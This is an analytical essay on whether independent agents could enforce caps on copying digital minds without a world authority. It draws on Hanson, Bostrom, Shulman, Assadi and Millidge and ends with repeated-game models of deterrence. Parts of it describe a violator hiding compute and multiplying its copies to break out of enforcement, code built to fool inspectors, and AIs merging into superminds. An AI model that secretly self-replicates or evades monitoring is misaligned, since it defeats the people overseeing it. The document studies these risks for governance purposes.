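# Limits on Copying Digital Minds: Could Independent AI Agents Enforce Them Without a Central Authority?

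## What a limit on copying would restrict, and why some want one

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an artificial intelligence or an emulation, which is a program that imitates the signalling in a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Emulations are still hypothetical, and philosophers disagree about whether any current AI counts as a mind. As with ordinary software, anyone with the file and a spare machine could run either kind again. A copy here means a separately running instance of a digital mind that starts from the same stored state as another. A copying limit is any agreed cap on the number of copies, on how fast anyone makes them, or on the computing power ("compute") that runs them.

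Several writers think a world with digital minds would need a limit on copying. Whether independent agents could enforce it on one another depends partly on what the limit counts.

### Copying compared with having children

Human parents wait nine months for a baby and about two decades for an adult worker, who will share only part of either parent's abilities. But a copied upload (an emulation) needs no upbringing or professional training and can start work at once, as the economist Robin Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First*. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book forecasting a world full of emulations, or "ems", Hanson wrote that a copy starts with exactly the original's memories and mental habits, and the two diverge only through their later experiences. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that the newest edition of a mind can immediately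 take over a deleted one's hardware, so economic pressure may favour very frequent erasure.

Running a copy of a present-day AI model already takes far less hardware than training the model. According to *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, a leading model commonly trains on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

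If one mind doubled its numbers every day, there would be 1,024 minds after ten days and about 1.07 billion (2^30) after thirty. The obstacle is hardware. At two dozen GPUs per copy, that many copies would need about 26 billion GPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, another common AI chip, at the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 GPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The copies would need about 13,000 times that.

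A single company's hardware makes a more realistic example. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models in 2025. If OpenAI gave all of them to one mind that copied itself daily, the number of copies could double fourteen times, to about 16,000, before the chips ran out on the fifteenth day.

After that, copying can go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate it doubles every seven and a half months, and thirty doublings take nineteen years. Digital minds might speed this up by building hardware themselves. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could then produce workers as fast as machines. At one doubling a month,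 thirty would take two and a half years. Copying would therefore take days while a party is filling machines it already has, and months or years once it has to acquire more.

### What a limit could count

A cap on the number of copies is probably the first kind of limit that comes to mind, but it needs a definition of one copy. For OpenAI's 2025 hardware, the count varies widely with the definition. At two dozen chips each, the hardware could run 20,000 instances. Dividing its computing power by a common guess at the human brain's speed, 10^15 operations a second, gives around 100,000 workers. Epoch AI instead compared the models' daily output of text with what a person gets through in a working day, and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Part of the gap exists because one running instance can work on many tasks at once. The parties would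 have to agree on whether each of those tasks is a copy before they could count anything.

A head count also doesn't measure how fast each mind runs. Hanson takes the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people, though they expect each further gain to cost more near the limits of the technology. A party that has used up its quota can therefore pay to run its existing minds faster. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a firm of 341 employees in which every four people have a boss, every four bosses have another, and so on up. Replacing the top 21 bosses with one mind that runs 21 times as fast would reduce the head count by 20 and leave the firm with as much management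 as before, probably better coordinated because a single mind doesn't need meetings to agree on decisions.

A cap on the rate of copying slows growth but doesn't limit the total number of minds. If every mind may make one copy a year, a population that starts with one mind reaches a billion in thirty years, instead of the thirty days it would take with one copy a day. Such a cap would also restrict copying that barely adds to the population. Hanson expects ems to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of the workday and end or retire by the end of it. A rule that counts every new copy would outlaw most spurs. A rule that counts new copies minus deletions would let a party make more copies by deleting old ones, which is a bad incentive if the copies have an interest in continuing to exist.

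A cap on compute limits both the number of minds and their speed, since a thousand minds at human speed need about as much compute as one mind at a thousand times human speed. Chips are also easier to count than the processes running on them, because they are physical objects. But the amount of thinking each chip supports keeps changing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Under a fixed compute cap, the working population could have grown by about the same factor without violating the cap.

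A compute cap would barely limit stored copies, because a copy that is not running uses almost no compute. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their experienced time. A party could stay within its cap for years while storing a million minds, then start them all on the day it obtains the machines. A cap tight enough to restrict copying would also restrict work that uses the same chips but involves no minds, such as weather forecasting. Compute still looks like the most workable of the three bases for a limit, because it removes the choice between numbers and speed. A compute cap would need regular tightening as efficiency improves, and probably a separate rule for stored copies.

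### Why some want a limit

The oldest argument is that copying would drive wages down. Hanson set it out in 1994 with an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more of her exist. If someone offers to fund a copy, she agrees as long as the copy could repay a loan for its hardware and still earn enough to find its life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest income that any such lawyer would accept. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones could fill every vacancy. Over many rounds of copying, the population comes to consist of capable minds who value life even when it is hard and who will work for very little.

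Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For digital minds, this means the population grows until income per mind falls to the cost of running one. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to fall toward the same level, which they call machine subsistence, and warn that humans and obsolete digital minds may be unable to live on it. Human wages might not fall at once. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, they rise while machines mainly complement human labour, and can fall later when machines mainly replace it.

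The wage argument assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other", as Hanson writes in a passage from *The Age of Em* that the economics site Econlib quoted in 2016. A limit on copying would be a way of organizing to avoid that competition.

Shulman and Bostrom also see a fiscal reason to limit copying. Suppose a state pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do. Every new copy then adds a claimant. Either the money runs out or the equal payment shrinks towards what a digital mind needs, which is less than a human can survive on. They compare this with a world in which people could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. They think human societies would very likely restrict that, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond to cover the child's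 needs, or by issuing permits under a quota.

Copying would also let the rich create voters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. They also want rules against creating minds that would lack adequately good lives, whether because of bad treatment or because of how the minds are built. Most human parents care about their children, but a firm or state that makes minds for profit may not care about them. A more general concern is that if nobody regulates reproduction, selection for whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and electorates.

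These reasons call for rather different rules. A country can protect its elections by making a mind share its vote with its copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, and it can protect its basic income with the bond. Neither measure caps the number of minds or needs much help from other countries. A rule against miserable lives restricts which minds anyone may create, so a single copy could breach it. Wages and selection are harder for one country to handle alone. Digital workers can sell their labour remotely, so if only one country limits copying, its workers still compete with cheap copies abroad, and its share of the world's minds shrinks. The case for a limit that binds independent parties everywhere rests mostly on those two problems.

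### Hanson's lightly regulated world

Hanson describes the Malthusian outcome at length and is fairly cheerful about it. In his book, ems live in a few dense cities, mostly in virtual reality, and work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Most wages go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. Ems earn little more than their hardware costs, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. Humans can no longer live on wages, but those who own property or shares live comfortably on the returns. In 1994 Hanson argued that total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off, and that politicians under pressure to act would do better to tax copies than to forbid them.

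In his 2012 talk, Hanson said he assumed little regulation because economists predict competitive markets with low regulation better than they predict anything else, and because such markets are the standard reference point for judging what an intervention would change. He added that he was not saying there should be no regulations. In *Will young ems be created?* (2016), the blogger Bayesian Investor asks how much of the low-regulation forecast comes from a wish to start with a simple scenario and add complexity later. A good deal of it seems to, since Hanson explains in his summary of the book that he chose some assumptions as the most likely and others for their simplicity. His picture of an unregulated world is therefore weak evidence that regulation would fail.

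Hanson's direct case against limits is much shorter. *The Age of Em* accepts that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but says this would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. The 1994 article says that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, a ban would only delay matters, because some country would eventually develop uploads. Even under a world government, people might copy in secret and use cryptography to hide it. The article does not say what would make a multilateral agreement strong enough. Other writers consider world government first. For example, *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list of ways the forecast could fail, opens with a world government or superpower that imposes population control on everyone.

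### Enforcement with nobody above the parties

Here, a party is an independent agent, or a group acting as one, that has accepted a copying limit. "Without a central authority" means that no body above the parties can force them to keep to it. They may still sign a treaty, share inspectors or set up a secretariat, as long as they detect and punish violations themselves. A party may also have plenty of authority over its own members. Hanson imagined families of copies that decide centrally how many more to make, to keep up the price of their labour, and such a family could count as one party. The opposite of having no central authority is what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

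A party violates the limit when it makes or runs more copies than the limit allows while others comply, which game theorists call defection. Enforcement needs three things. Each party must expect to gain more from the limit's survival than it could by exceeding the limit. The others must be able to detect violations early, because a party with idle chips could turn one mind into thousands within two weeks. And someone must punish violators, even though the punisher may lose trade or risk a fight, and every party would rather another did it. A state hires police to do this, but independent parties need their own reasons to punish.

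## The argument that only a single world authority could hold the limit

Hanson left open the possibility that strong multilateral agreements could stop copying. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), argued that only a singleton, or single world authority, could restrain reproduction for long, because any smaller power that tried would lose ground to rivals that did not.

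Bostrom's worry was broader than wages. He asked what would happen if competition among uploads favoured minds without consciousness, or conscious minds that do nothing but work, over what he calls "eudaemonic" agents, who also spend time on things like friendship, humour and art for their own sake. He saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that this is where competition leads. But if it is, the remedy would be to change which kinds of mind reproduce fastest. He counts the duplication of uploads as reproduction, so a copying limit would be one such remedy. Applied to copying, his argument runs roughly as follows:

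1. In a world of several independent powers, each can limit copying only in its own territory.
2. Unless the limit happens to maximize that power's total output, it makes the power less productive than it could be.
3. Powers without a limit put everything into output and grow faster.
4. In the long run, the restrained powers become marginal, die out or drop the limit. The selection that they had stopped among their own minds goes on among the powers instead.
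5. A singleton has no outside competitors, so no selection at a higher level can penalize its restraint.
6. Therefore only a singleton can hold the limit.

Bostrom adds that powers that limit copying may give up their limits long before anyone overtakes them. A power that expects to be overtaken has a reason to relax its limit now, and because uploads can multiply so quickly, it could be overtaken soon. So whether a limit survives depends partly on what the parties expect of each other. It will probably fail if they expect it to, but expecting the others to punish violations would help to hold it.

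### The cost of restraint

Bostrom makes an exception for restraint that maximizes output, and some restraint is profitable. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a group that has developed an unusually productive emulation. If the emulation copies itself as much as it can, wages fall and the group captures little of the value it created. The group can charge more if there are fewer copies, and spend the profit on further research. But this works only while the group has a monopoly on workers of that quality, and it gives the group no reason to accept a limit set by others.

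A cap on head count might also cost a party little, because it can compensate by running its minds faster. But any binding compute cap forces the party to give up chips that would have earned money. Bostrom suggests that taxing harmful activities and subsidizing the minds worth protecting would cost less than a ban, because the activity could continue wherever it was most valuable. A tax on copies would work the same way but would still reduce output somewhat.

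Countries do accept disadvantages like this for a long time. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and so have less energy and more pollution. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries though they are not obviously the most competitive available. Assadi gives two reasons why countries may not always be able to accept such disadvantages. People today live far above subsistence, but they could lose that surplus if growth reaches a physical limit while population keeps rising. Technology also changes too fast today for selection to spread the institutions that suit any one level of it, but that change may slow down.

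Unlimited copying could use up the surplus much sooner, but parties that keep the limit would still have a surplus to spend on maintaining it. The problem for them is that a violator could produce more in total, even though it would be poorer per mind.

### From faster growth to domination

Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until the other dies out, or the other can survive, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while its share of the world's wealth shrinks. He regards both as disasters, because even in the milder case most of the universe's resources go to agents who do nothing worthwhile with them. But the difference matters for whether a treaty survives, because a party with a shrinking share can still trade, defend itself and perhaps punish violations.

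The share shrinks faster when growth is faster. Suppose two powers start out equal and a copying limit reduces one power's growth rate by a tenth. By the time its rival has doubled ten times, it has doubled nine times and is half its rival's size. National economies have doubled roughly every thirty years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that pace, the gap would take three centuries to open. If the rival doubled every month, it would take ten months. By then the slower power would be 512 times its original size and would probably still be hard to conquer.

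Growth could also speed up as economies get larger, because AI lets them turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), so in practice the model stops applying there. By the time the larger of two economies reaches that point, one that started half as large has only doubled.

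Countries that trade extensively grow as a bloc, so a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others if they trade with one another. This could favour a copying limit, because under the same equation, parties with three quarters of world output could lose almost two thirds of their k to the limit and still outgrow a violator with the other quarter, provided they stopped trading with it. But the runaway growth comes from making more AI workers, which the limit restricts, so a strict limit might well reduce their k by more than two thirds.

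A majority that outgrows the rest also sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties shut out the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later shut out the remaining 25. Parties who foresee this may prefer a rule that no faction outgrows the others. Forethought doubts that this worry would always restrain a bloc, since a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or the bloc could be a single country whose government could stop its regions from breaking away.

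Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The objection it found most persuasive was that laggards can catch up by copying the leader's technology. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that even a small nation could do it with a large enough head start in using AI to improve AI, if the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. Those conditions might well fail under a copying limit, because attacks and embargoes are the punishments available to independent parties. Bostrom's premises describe a power that restrains itself while its rivals grow, and don't cover a group of powers that restrain themselves and also act against anyone who doesn't.

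Bostrom notes that even perfectly enforced property rights would not protect resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a limit that covered only Earth could leave its parties free to race for the rest of the solar system.

History doesn't clearly support either side. Bostrom sees a long trend towards larger political units, with a singleton as its logical end. Assadi replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world. In *pause at least after unipolarity*, another LessWrong discussion, a participant asked why Bertrand Russell had been wrong to predict in 1950 that the century would end in world government, global war or a collapse of population. A commenter quoted there thought people more often suggest that a world with many powers is unstable than demonstrate it, which seems right. But an economy that doubles every thirty years doubles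 less than twice in fifty, so Russell's failed prediction is weak evidence about economies that could double twice in two months.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom would probably answer that a group of powers able to restrain all its rivals is already a singleton. His 2004 list of possible singletons includes a democratic world government, a dictatorship and a dominant superintelligent machine, but also a stable alliance of leading powers and a widely shared moral code that includes provisions for its own enforcement.

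Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, explains that such a code could spread by requiring its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor compliance well enough, the rest may find it in their interest to join. If everyone does, and the code is specific enough to coordinate all of world society, he counts the result as a singleton.

If the code included a copying limit, enforcement would be decentralized. A singleton and decentralized enforcement can therefore overlap, and someone who thinks independent parties could permanently hold a worldwide limit may not be disagreeing with Bostrom. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he discusses "unification by treaty" as one way a singleton could form in a world that already has several superintelligent systems. The benefits he lists include avoiding wars and arms races.

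Bostrom groups all these arrangements together because they can solve global coordination problems. This makes his conclusion nearly true by definition. Keeping everyone to a copying limit is a global coordination problem, so any arrangement that managed it could count as a singleton for that reason alone. If "singleton" is defined this broadly, there is little left to dispute about whether a limit needs one.

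On a stricter reading, a singleton must also have two powers that Bostrom describes: it could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A treaty that capped compute and left its parties independent in everything else would have neither power. If it held the limit, it would be a counterexample to the claim that only a singleton can. A limit that held for a few decades, with some cheating, would fall short of the stability Bostrom asks for but could still be worth having.

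The type of singleton also matters for safety. Bostrom warns that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad, with no outside state to overtake it, intervene or serve as a better example. Parties that share one rule about copying but otherwise run their own affairs would keep some of the protection that independent states provide. Calling a successful alliance a singleton also leaves open whether independent parties could build one and what they should do when a member cheats.

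### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi distinguishes possibilities that Bostrom's term groups together. He is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the historical example of early farmers, who were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers but tended to win when the two fought over territory, because farming fed more people per area of land.

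He thinks any of three conditions could, in principle, stop this kind of pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

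Assadi gives no numbers, but someone who put each of the three probabilities at 70% would have to accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. He argues that dismissing this possibility requires great confidence that at least one of the conditions will hold.

As examples of multilateral coordination, he cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who divided up their fishing spots and enforced the arrangement themselves, and the international campaign against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Internet networks also route traffic to one another without an authority that could force them to.

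Assadi expects rational parties to fail to coordinate mainly because they may have different information about each other's strength and may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement. Technology could help with both problems. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let a party show that it is under its copying limit without disclosing what its minds are working on. Reliable lie detection, if anyone invents it, would similarly let a party show what it intends. To make promises more credible, parties could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they cheat, so nobody has to collect a fine afterwards. They might also build treaty bots, AIs designed to enforce an agreement between their makers.

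But technology could equally make deception easier. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because a neural network's inner workings may be about as opaque to the AI itself as our brains are to us. Even ordinary code can fool experts. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked sound to expert readers but could give false results. The winning program changed the number of bytes it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead, and a state could take credit for dismantling a weapon it still had.

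Commitment is also harder when a concession makes the other side stronger. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they consider giving it 60% of the disputed resources. The weaker country may still refuse, because its rival could use those resources to back further demands. Copying quotas would have the same problem, because a party that won a larger quota would have more workers, and so more power, in the next round of negotiations.

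If defenders had a strong advantage, a party could limit its own copying and ignore everyone else, because nobody could conquer it. Assadi thinks isolation may once have given some hunter-gatherers on remote islands this kind of security, until farmers learned to reach them by ship. But strong defences would also protect treaty violators from punishment, which would make it harder for a group to impose a limit on the world.

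Assadi admits that the line between coordination and government is blurry. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate force. Assadi cannot say whether the American states were one state or many by that definition from 1781 to 1789, when only the Articles of Confederation joined them. A worldwide confederation to limit copying would raise the same question. It seems more useful to ask what the confederation could do to a member that cheated.

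### Competition as a source of enforcement

The arguments so far treat competition as the force a limit has to overcome. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 that competition also produces cooperation. A group that works together is stronger than the same individuals fighting each other, so selection favours groups. But a group stays together only if it can deal with members who take the benefits without contributing, so selection also favours ways of punishing them. Millidge thinks that human anger at cheats evolved for this purpose, and that envy is useful because it makes people resist anyone becoming too powerful.

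He expects something similar in a world of many AIs, but only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can resist any one of them. They must be able to gain from working together and communicate well enough to organize. They also need to meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved, because an agent that will never meet its partner again has no selfish reason to cooperate.

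AIs might meet several of these conditions better than humans do. Millidge suggests that they could read each other's internal states, remember a betrayal for as long as they exist, and plan so far ahead that no final round gives them a reason to cheat. Equal power is the doubtful condition. He stresses that being more powerful than anyone else is far from being more powerful than everyone else combined, and thinks coalitions still work against a party between those two points. Enforcing a copying limit would also depend on such coalitions. A party that had secretly multiplied might already be the strongest, and the others would have to act while they were still stronger together.

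In an earlier essay on worlds with many AIs, Millidge wrote that a rogue AI can be contained if offence has no great advantage over defence and enough of the other AIs are well behaved. He also wrote that one AI can pull away from the rest by improving itself only if the time it takes to double its abilities is much shorter than its lead over its closest competitor. Copying could close or widen the gap between rivals, depending on who has spare chips.

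Some people who replied to the talk objected that an AI with more chips can run more copies of itself, so it needs partners less than a human would. Some argued that agents who cooperate for strategic reasons will betray their allies as soon as they benefit from doing so. Others pointed out that people have cooperated mostly with people of similar power and have treated weaker animals badly, so a coalition of AIs might leave humans out.

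The last objection is more about who benefits from enforcement than whether it works. Treaty members don't have to like one another, because strategic cooperation is enough as long as they don't gain by cheating. The first two objections are more serious, because unlimited copying can change what is in a party's interest. A party that cooperates only out of self-interest may stop once it can make all the partners it needs.

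Millidge himself was not sure that a world of many AIs would stay that way. If AIs can share thoughts directly or merge, the difficulties of coordination that have kept human empires small may mostly disappear. Groups might then combine into "superminds", and perhaps finally into one. By September 2026, Beren (2026) described AI as apparently setting the world up for that transition. This is a problem for decentralized enforcement, because the easy communication and minds open to inspection that would help independent parties police each other would also make it easier for them to stop being independent.

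Millidge expects even a supermind to need defences against members that start copying themselves for their own benefit, and compares such members to cancer cells.

### Clans of copies

The kind of group that Shulman's 2010 paper calls a superorganism might largely avoid this problem. It consists of copies of one emulation who share its aims and will accept deletion to advance them, and it is a strong form of what Hanson called a clan. Its members could refrain from excess reproduction without courts or police to force them. To keep their aims from drifting apart, the group could delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the same stored state, which it had already tested for loyalty.

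Some people might be suitable founders for such a clan. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might see being deleted while a recent copy carries on as little worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of something they value more, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

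If such a clan joined a treaty as a single party, the others would not need to police each member. But the same willingness to be deleted would make clans strong competitors. A clan could save a worker at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A clan could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. In a market where wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage could let clans outbid everyone else for machines.

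A country could forbid these practices, but Shulman expects that it would then grow much more slowly. Within weeks or months, countries that allowed them might gain enough economic and military power to force it to give in. He therefore concludes, much as Bostrom does, that clans would come to predominate without a singleton able to control selection. To bind the strongest competitors, a treaty would have to include the clans and offer them terms they preferred to competing freely.

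The authority would also have to be able to punish those who broke the limit. Shulman imagines an attacker that can destroy its rival completely but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to the rival's retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but for a clan of copies the loss may be no worse than routine deletion, since it could restart the lost members on captured hardware. Threatening to delete a clan's copies might therefore do little to deter it from breaking the limit. Taking away its chips would be a harsher punishment, because the clan could not then restart the copies.

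## When breaking the limit pays: a worked model

The threat of losing its chips will deter a clan from breaking a copying limit only if it expects to lose more from the punishment than it gains from the extra copies. Economists study this kind of choice with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same decision over and over. A simple repeated game shows how good detection has to be for a purely self-interested clan to obey the limit. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows what a digital mind would gain by breaking it.

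### The condition for compliance

In each period, a party earns h if everyone complies and g if it alone violates the limit. Once the others discover a violation, the agreement collapses, everyone copies freely, and each party earns d in every later period. A party earns the most when it alone violates the limit and the least after the agreement collapses, so g > h > d.

The party values a payoff in the next period δ (delta) times as much as the same payoff now. A patient party has a δ close to 1. Danger also lowers δ. A party with a 10% chance of dying out each period has a δ of at most 0.9, however patient it is. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the others discover a violation in the period when it happens.

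Suppose a party violates the limit for one period. It gains g − h. With probability q the others find out, and it then loses h − d in every period from the next one onwards. Later losses count for less, so the whole series is worth δ(h − d)/(1 − δ) today. Violating doesn't pay if

g − h ≤ q × δ(h − d)/(1 − δ),

or, solved for q,

q ≥ (1 − δ)(g − h) / (δ(h − d)).

A party that gets away with one violation faces the same choice in the next period. So if one violation isn't worthwhile, a series of them isn't either.

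If h = 3, g = 5 and d = 1, a violator gains 2 now and risks losing 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, those later losses are worth 18 today, so a detection probability of 1/9 is enough to deter violations. At δ = 0.5, they are worth only 2, and the others would have to detect every violation. If δ is any lower, even perfect detection doesn't deter violations.

When q = 1, this is the textbook condition for cooperation. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, notes that the condition doesn't include the number of parties. If everyone sees every violation and the payoffs stay the same, 1,000 parties can keep an agreement as easily as two can, although getting that many to join is a separate problem.

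The parties can make compliance easier by raising q, though closer inspection may expose secrets that a rival could use. They can also increase the loss from collapse. If a violator lost trade worth another 2 per period, the required q at δ = 0.9 would fall from 1/9 to 1/18, because losing trade adds to the punishment without adding to the gain from cheating. Adding a second, identical agreement wouldn't help. Wolitzky describes a 1990 result by Bernheim and Whinston about firms that collude in several identical markets. A firm that means to cheat will cheat in all of them at once, so its gain rises in proportion to its punishment.

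The value of δ depends on how long a period lasts, which may be a special problem for deterring fast minds. Suppose a mind runs a thousand times faster than a human and discounts its income by 1% for each year it experiences. It would then value income a calendar year away at less than 1/20,000 as much as income now, so hardly any penalty that arrived a year late would deter it. A mind that cared about its clan's future for its own sake might be far more patient.

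### Gains that compound

So far, a violator in the model gains the same g in every period. But extra copies can earn money to buy more hardware, which runs more copies. Suppose a violator starts with hidden compute equal to 1% of the enforcers' combined compute and doubles it every period, while the enforcers keep to the limit and don't grow. It needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to match them. It has 64% of their compute after six periods and 128% after seven. If the enforcers can no longer punish a violator as large as themselves, breakout happens during the seventh period.

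At q = 1/9, which was just enough to deter a violator in the standard model, the violator escapes detection for seven periods with probability (8/9)⁷, or 44%. At q = 1/2 the chance is 1 in 128. A violator that starts with more compute has a shorter way to go:

| Violator's starting compute, as a share of the enforcers' | Periods to breakout | Chance of escaping at q = 1/9 | Chance of escaping at q = 1/2 |
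|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 44% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4 | 62% | 6% |
| 25% | 2 | 79% | 25% |

Breakout also makes violation more tempting, because a party that reaches it never suffers the collapse. Suppose the violator starting at 1% earns 5 per period while it grows, and 5 per period forever after that if it gets through seven periods. At δ = 0.9 and q = 1/9, violating is then worth about 34 today, compared with 30 for complying. Deterring the violator takes a q of about 16%. If breakout were worth 100 per period, because the winner could take what the others have, the required q would be about 41%. Some parties may not respond to deterrence, because they misjudge the odds or want to dominate whatever the consequences. The enforcers then have to rely on finding such a party in time, and the table shows how often they would fail.

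Assuming that q stays constant may be too pessimistic, because a bigger hidden operation draws more power and needs more suppliers. If every 1% of hidden compute had its own independent 1-in-9 chance of discovery each period, the chance of getting through all seven periods would fall to about one in three million. But a violator that kept all its chips in one well-disguised building would regain much of the advantage it has under a constant q, since adding chips there might not make discovery more likely. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a party can expand without becoming easier to detect.

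Other assumptions are too optimistic. If the enforcers need two periods to agree on and carry out a response, they have to discover the violation within the first five, and at q = 1/9 they would fail 55% of the time. A violator may also become too dangerous to punish long before it matches the enforcers' compute. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. If 5% of the enforcers' compute were enough to deter an attack, a violator starting at 1% would need only three periods to get there. It would escape 70% of the time at q = 1/9 and 12.5% of the time at q = 1/2.

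How long seven doublings take depends on the hardware. A party that has enough idle chips and doubles its copies daily needs a week. A party that could grow no faster than the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025 would need more than four years, enough time for four annual inspections. If each inspection had a 50% chance of finding the violation, about 6% of violators would escape detection. Enforcers should therefore probably worry more about a party's idle chips than about its purchases of new ones.

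### False alarms

So far, the model also leaves out false accusations. If 1,000 honest parties each face a 1% chance of being falsely accused in each period, about ten will be accused per period. An agreement that collapsed at the first accusation would almost certainly not survive its first period. Even with ten parties, it would last about ten periods on average.

A real violator would also be hard to identify. If one of the 1,000 parties is cheating and q = 1/2, only about one accusation in 21 is true. The parties could require a second, independent check before punishing anyone. That would cut false accusations to about one every ten periods, but if the second check also misses half of all violations, the overall detection probability falls to 1/4. The violator that started at 1% would then reach breakout 13% of the time.

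Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how an agreement could survive errors of this kind. They modelled a cartel whose members hold back production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price was caused by cheating or weak demand. Whenever the market price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

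In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so only a fall in demand triggers a price war. The firms know this but still start price wars, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could safely overproduce and the cartel would fail. They also need to watch the same public signal, or some would start a price war while others carried on as before.

Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. If a copying limit collapsed as often and for as long, its parties would earn an average of 2.6 per period instead of 3. A temporary collapse also deters less than a permanent one. If it lasts ten periods, the q needed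 for deterrence at δ = 0.9 rises from 11% to 17%. Green and Porter note that a cartel may do best by restraining output somewhat less than a monopolist would, because milder restraint needs fewer and shorter price wars. By the same reasoning, a somewhat looser copying limit might be worth more to its parties than a strict one.

However, the copying equivalent of a price war, a period of free copying, would be a much worse enforcement tool. Firms can end a price war by producing less, but copies made during a period of free copying still exist when it ends, so returning to the old limit means stopping or deleting them. If the parties' populations doubled every period, a ten-period collapse triggered by a false alarm would multiply them by about a thousand.

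The parties can avoid most of this if they can tell who probably cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, also assume that everyone sees only a noisy public outcome. Their central condition is that a violation by one party must change the odds of the outcomes differently from a violation by any other. Then the evidence, though never certain, points towards a particular party, and sufficiently patient parties can sustain nearly any arrangement that leaves them all better off than they would be if it collapsed. According to a passage from the paper quoted in an economist's memo, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), equilibria like Green and Porter's have to be wasteful only because they treat all the firms alike.

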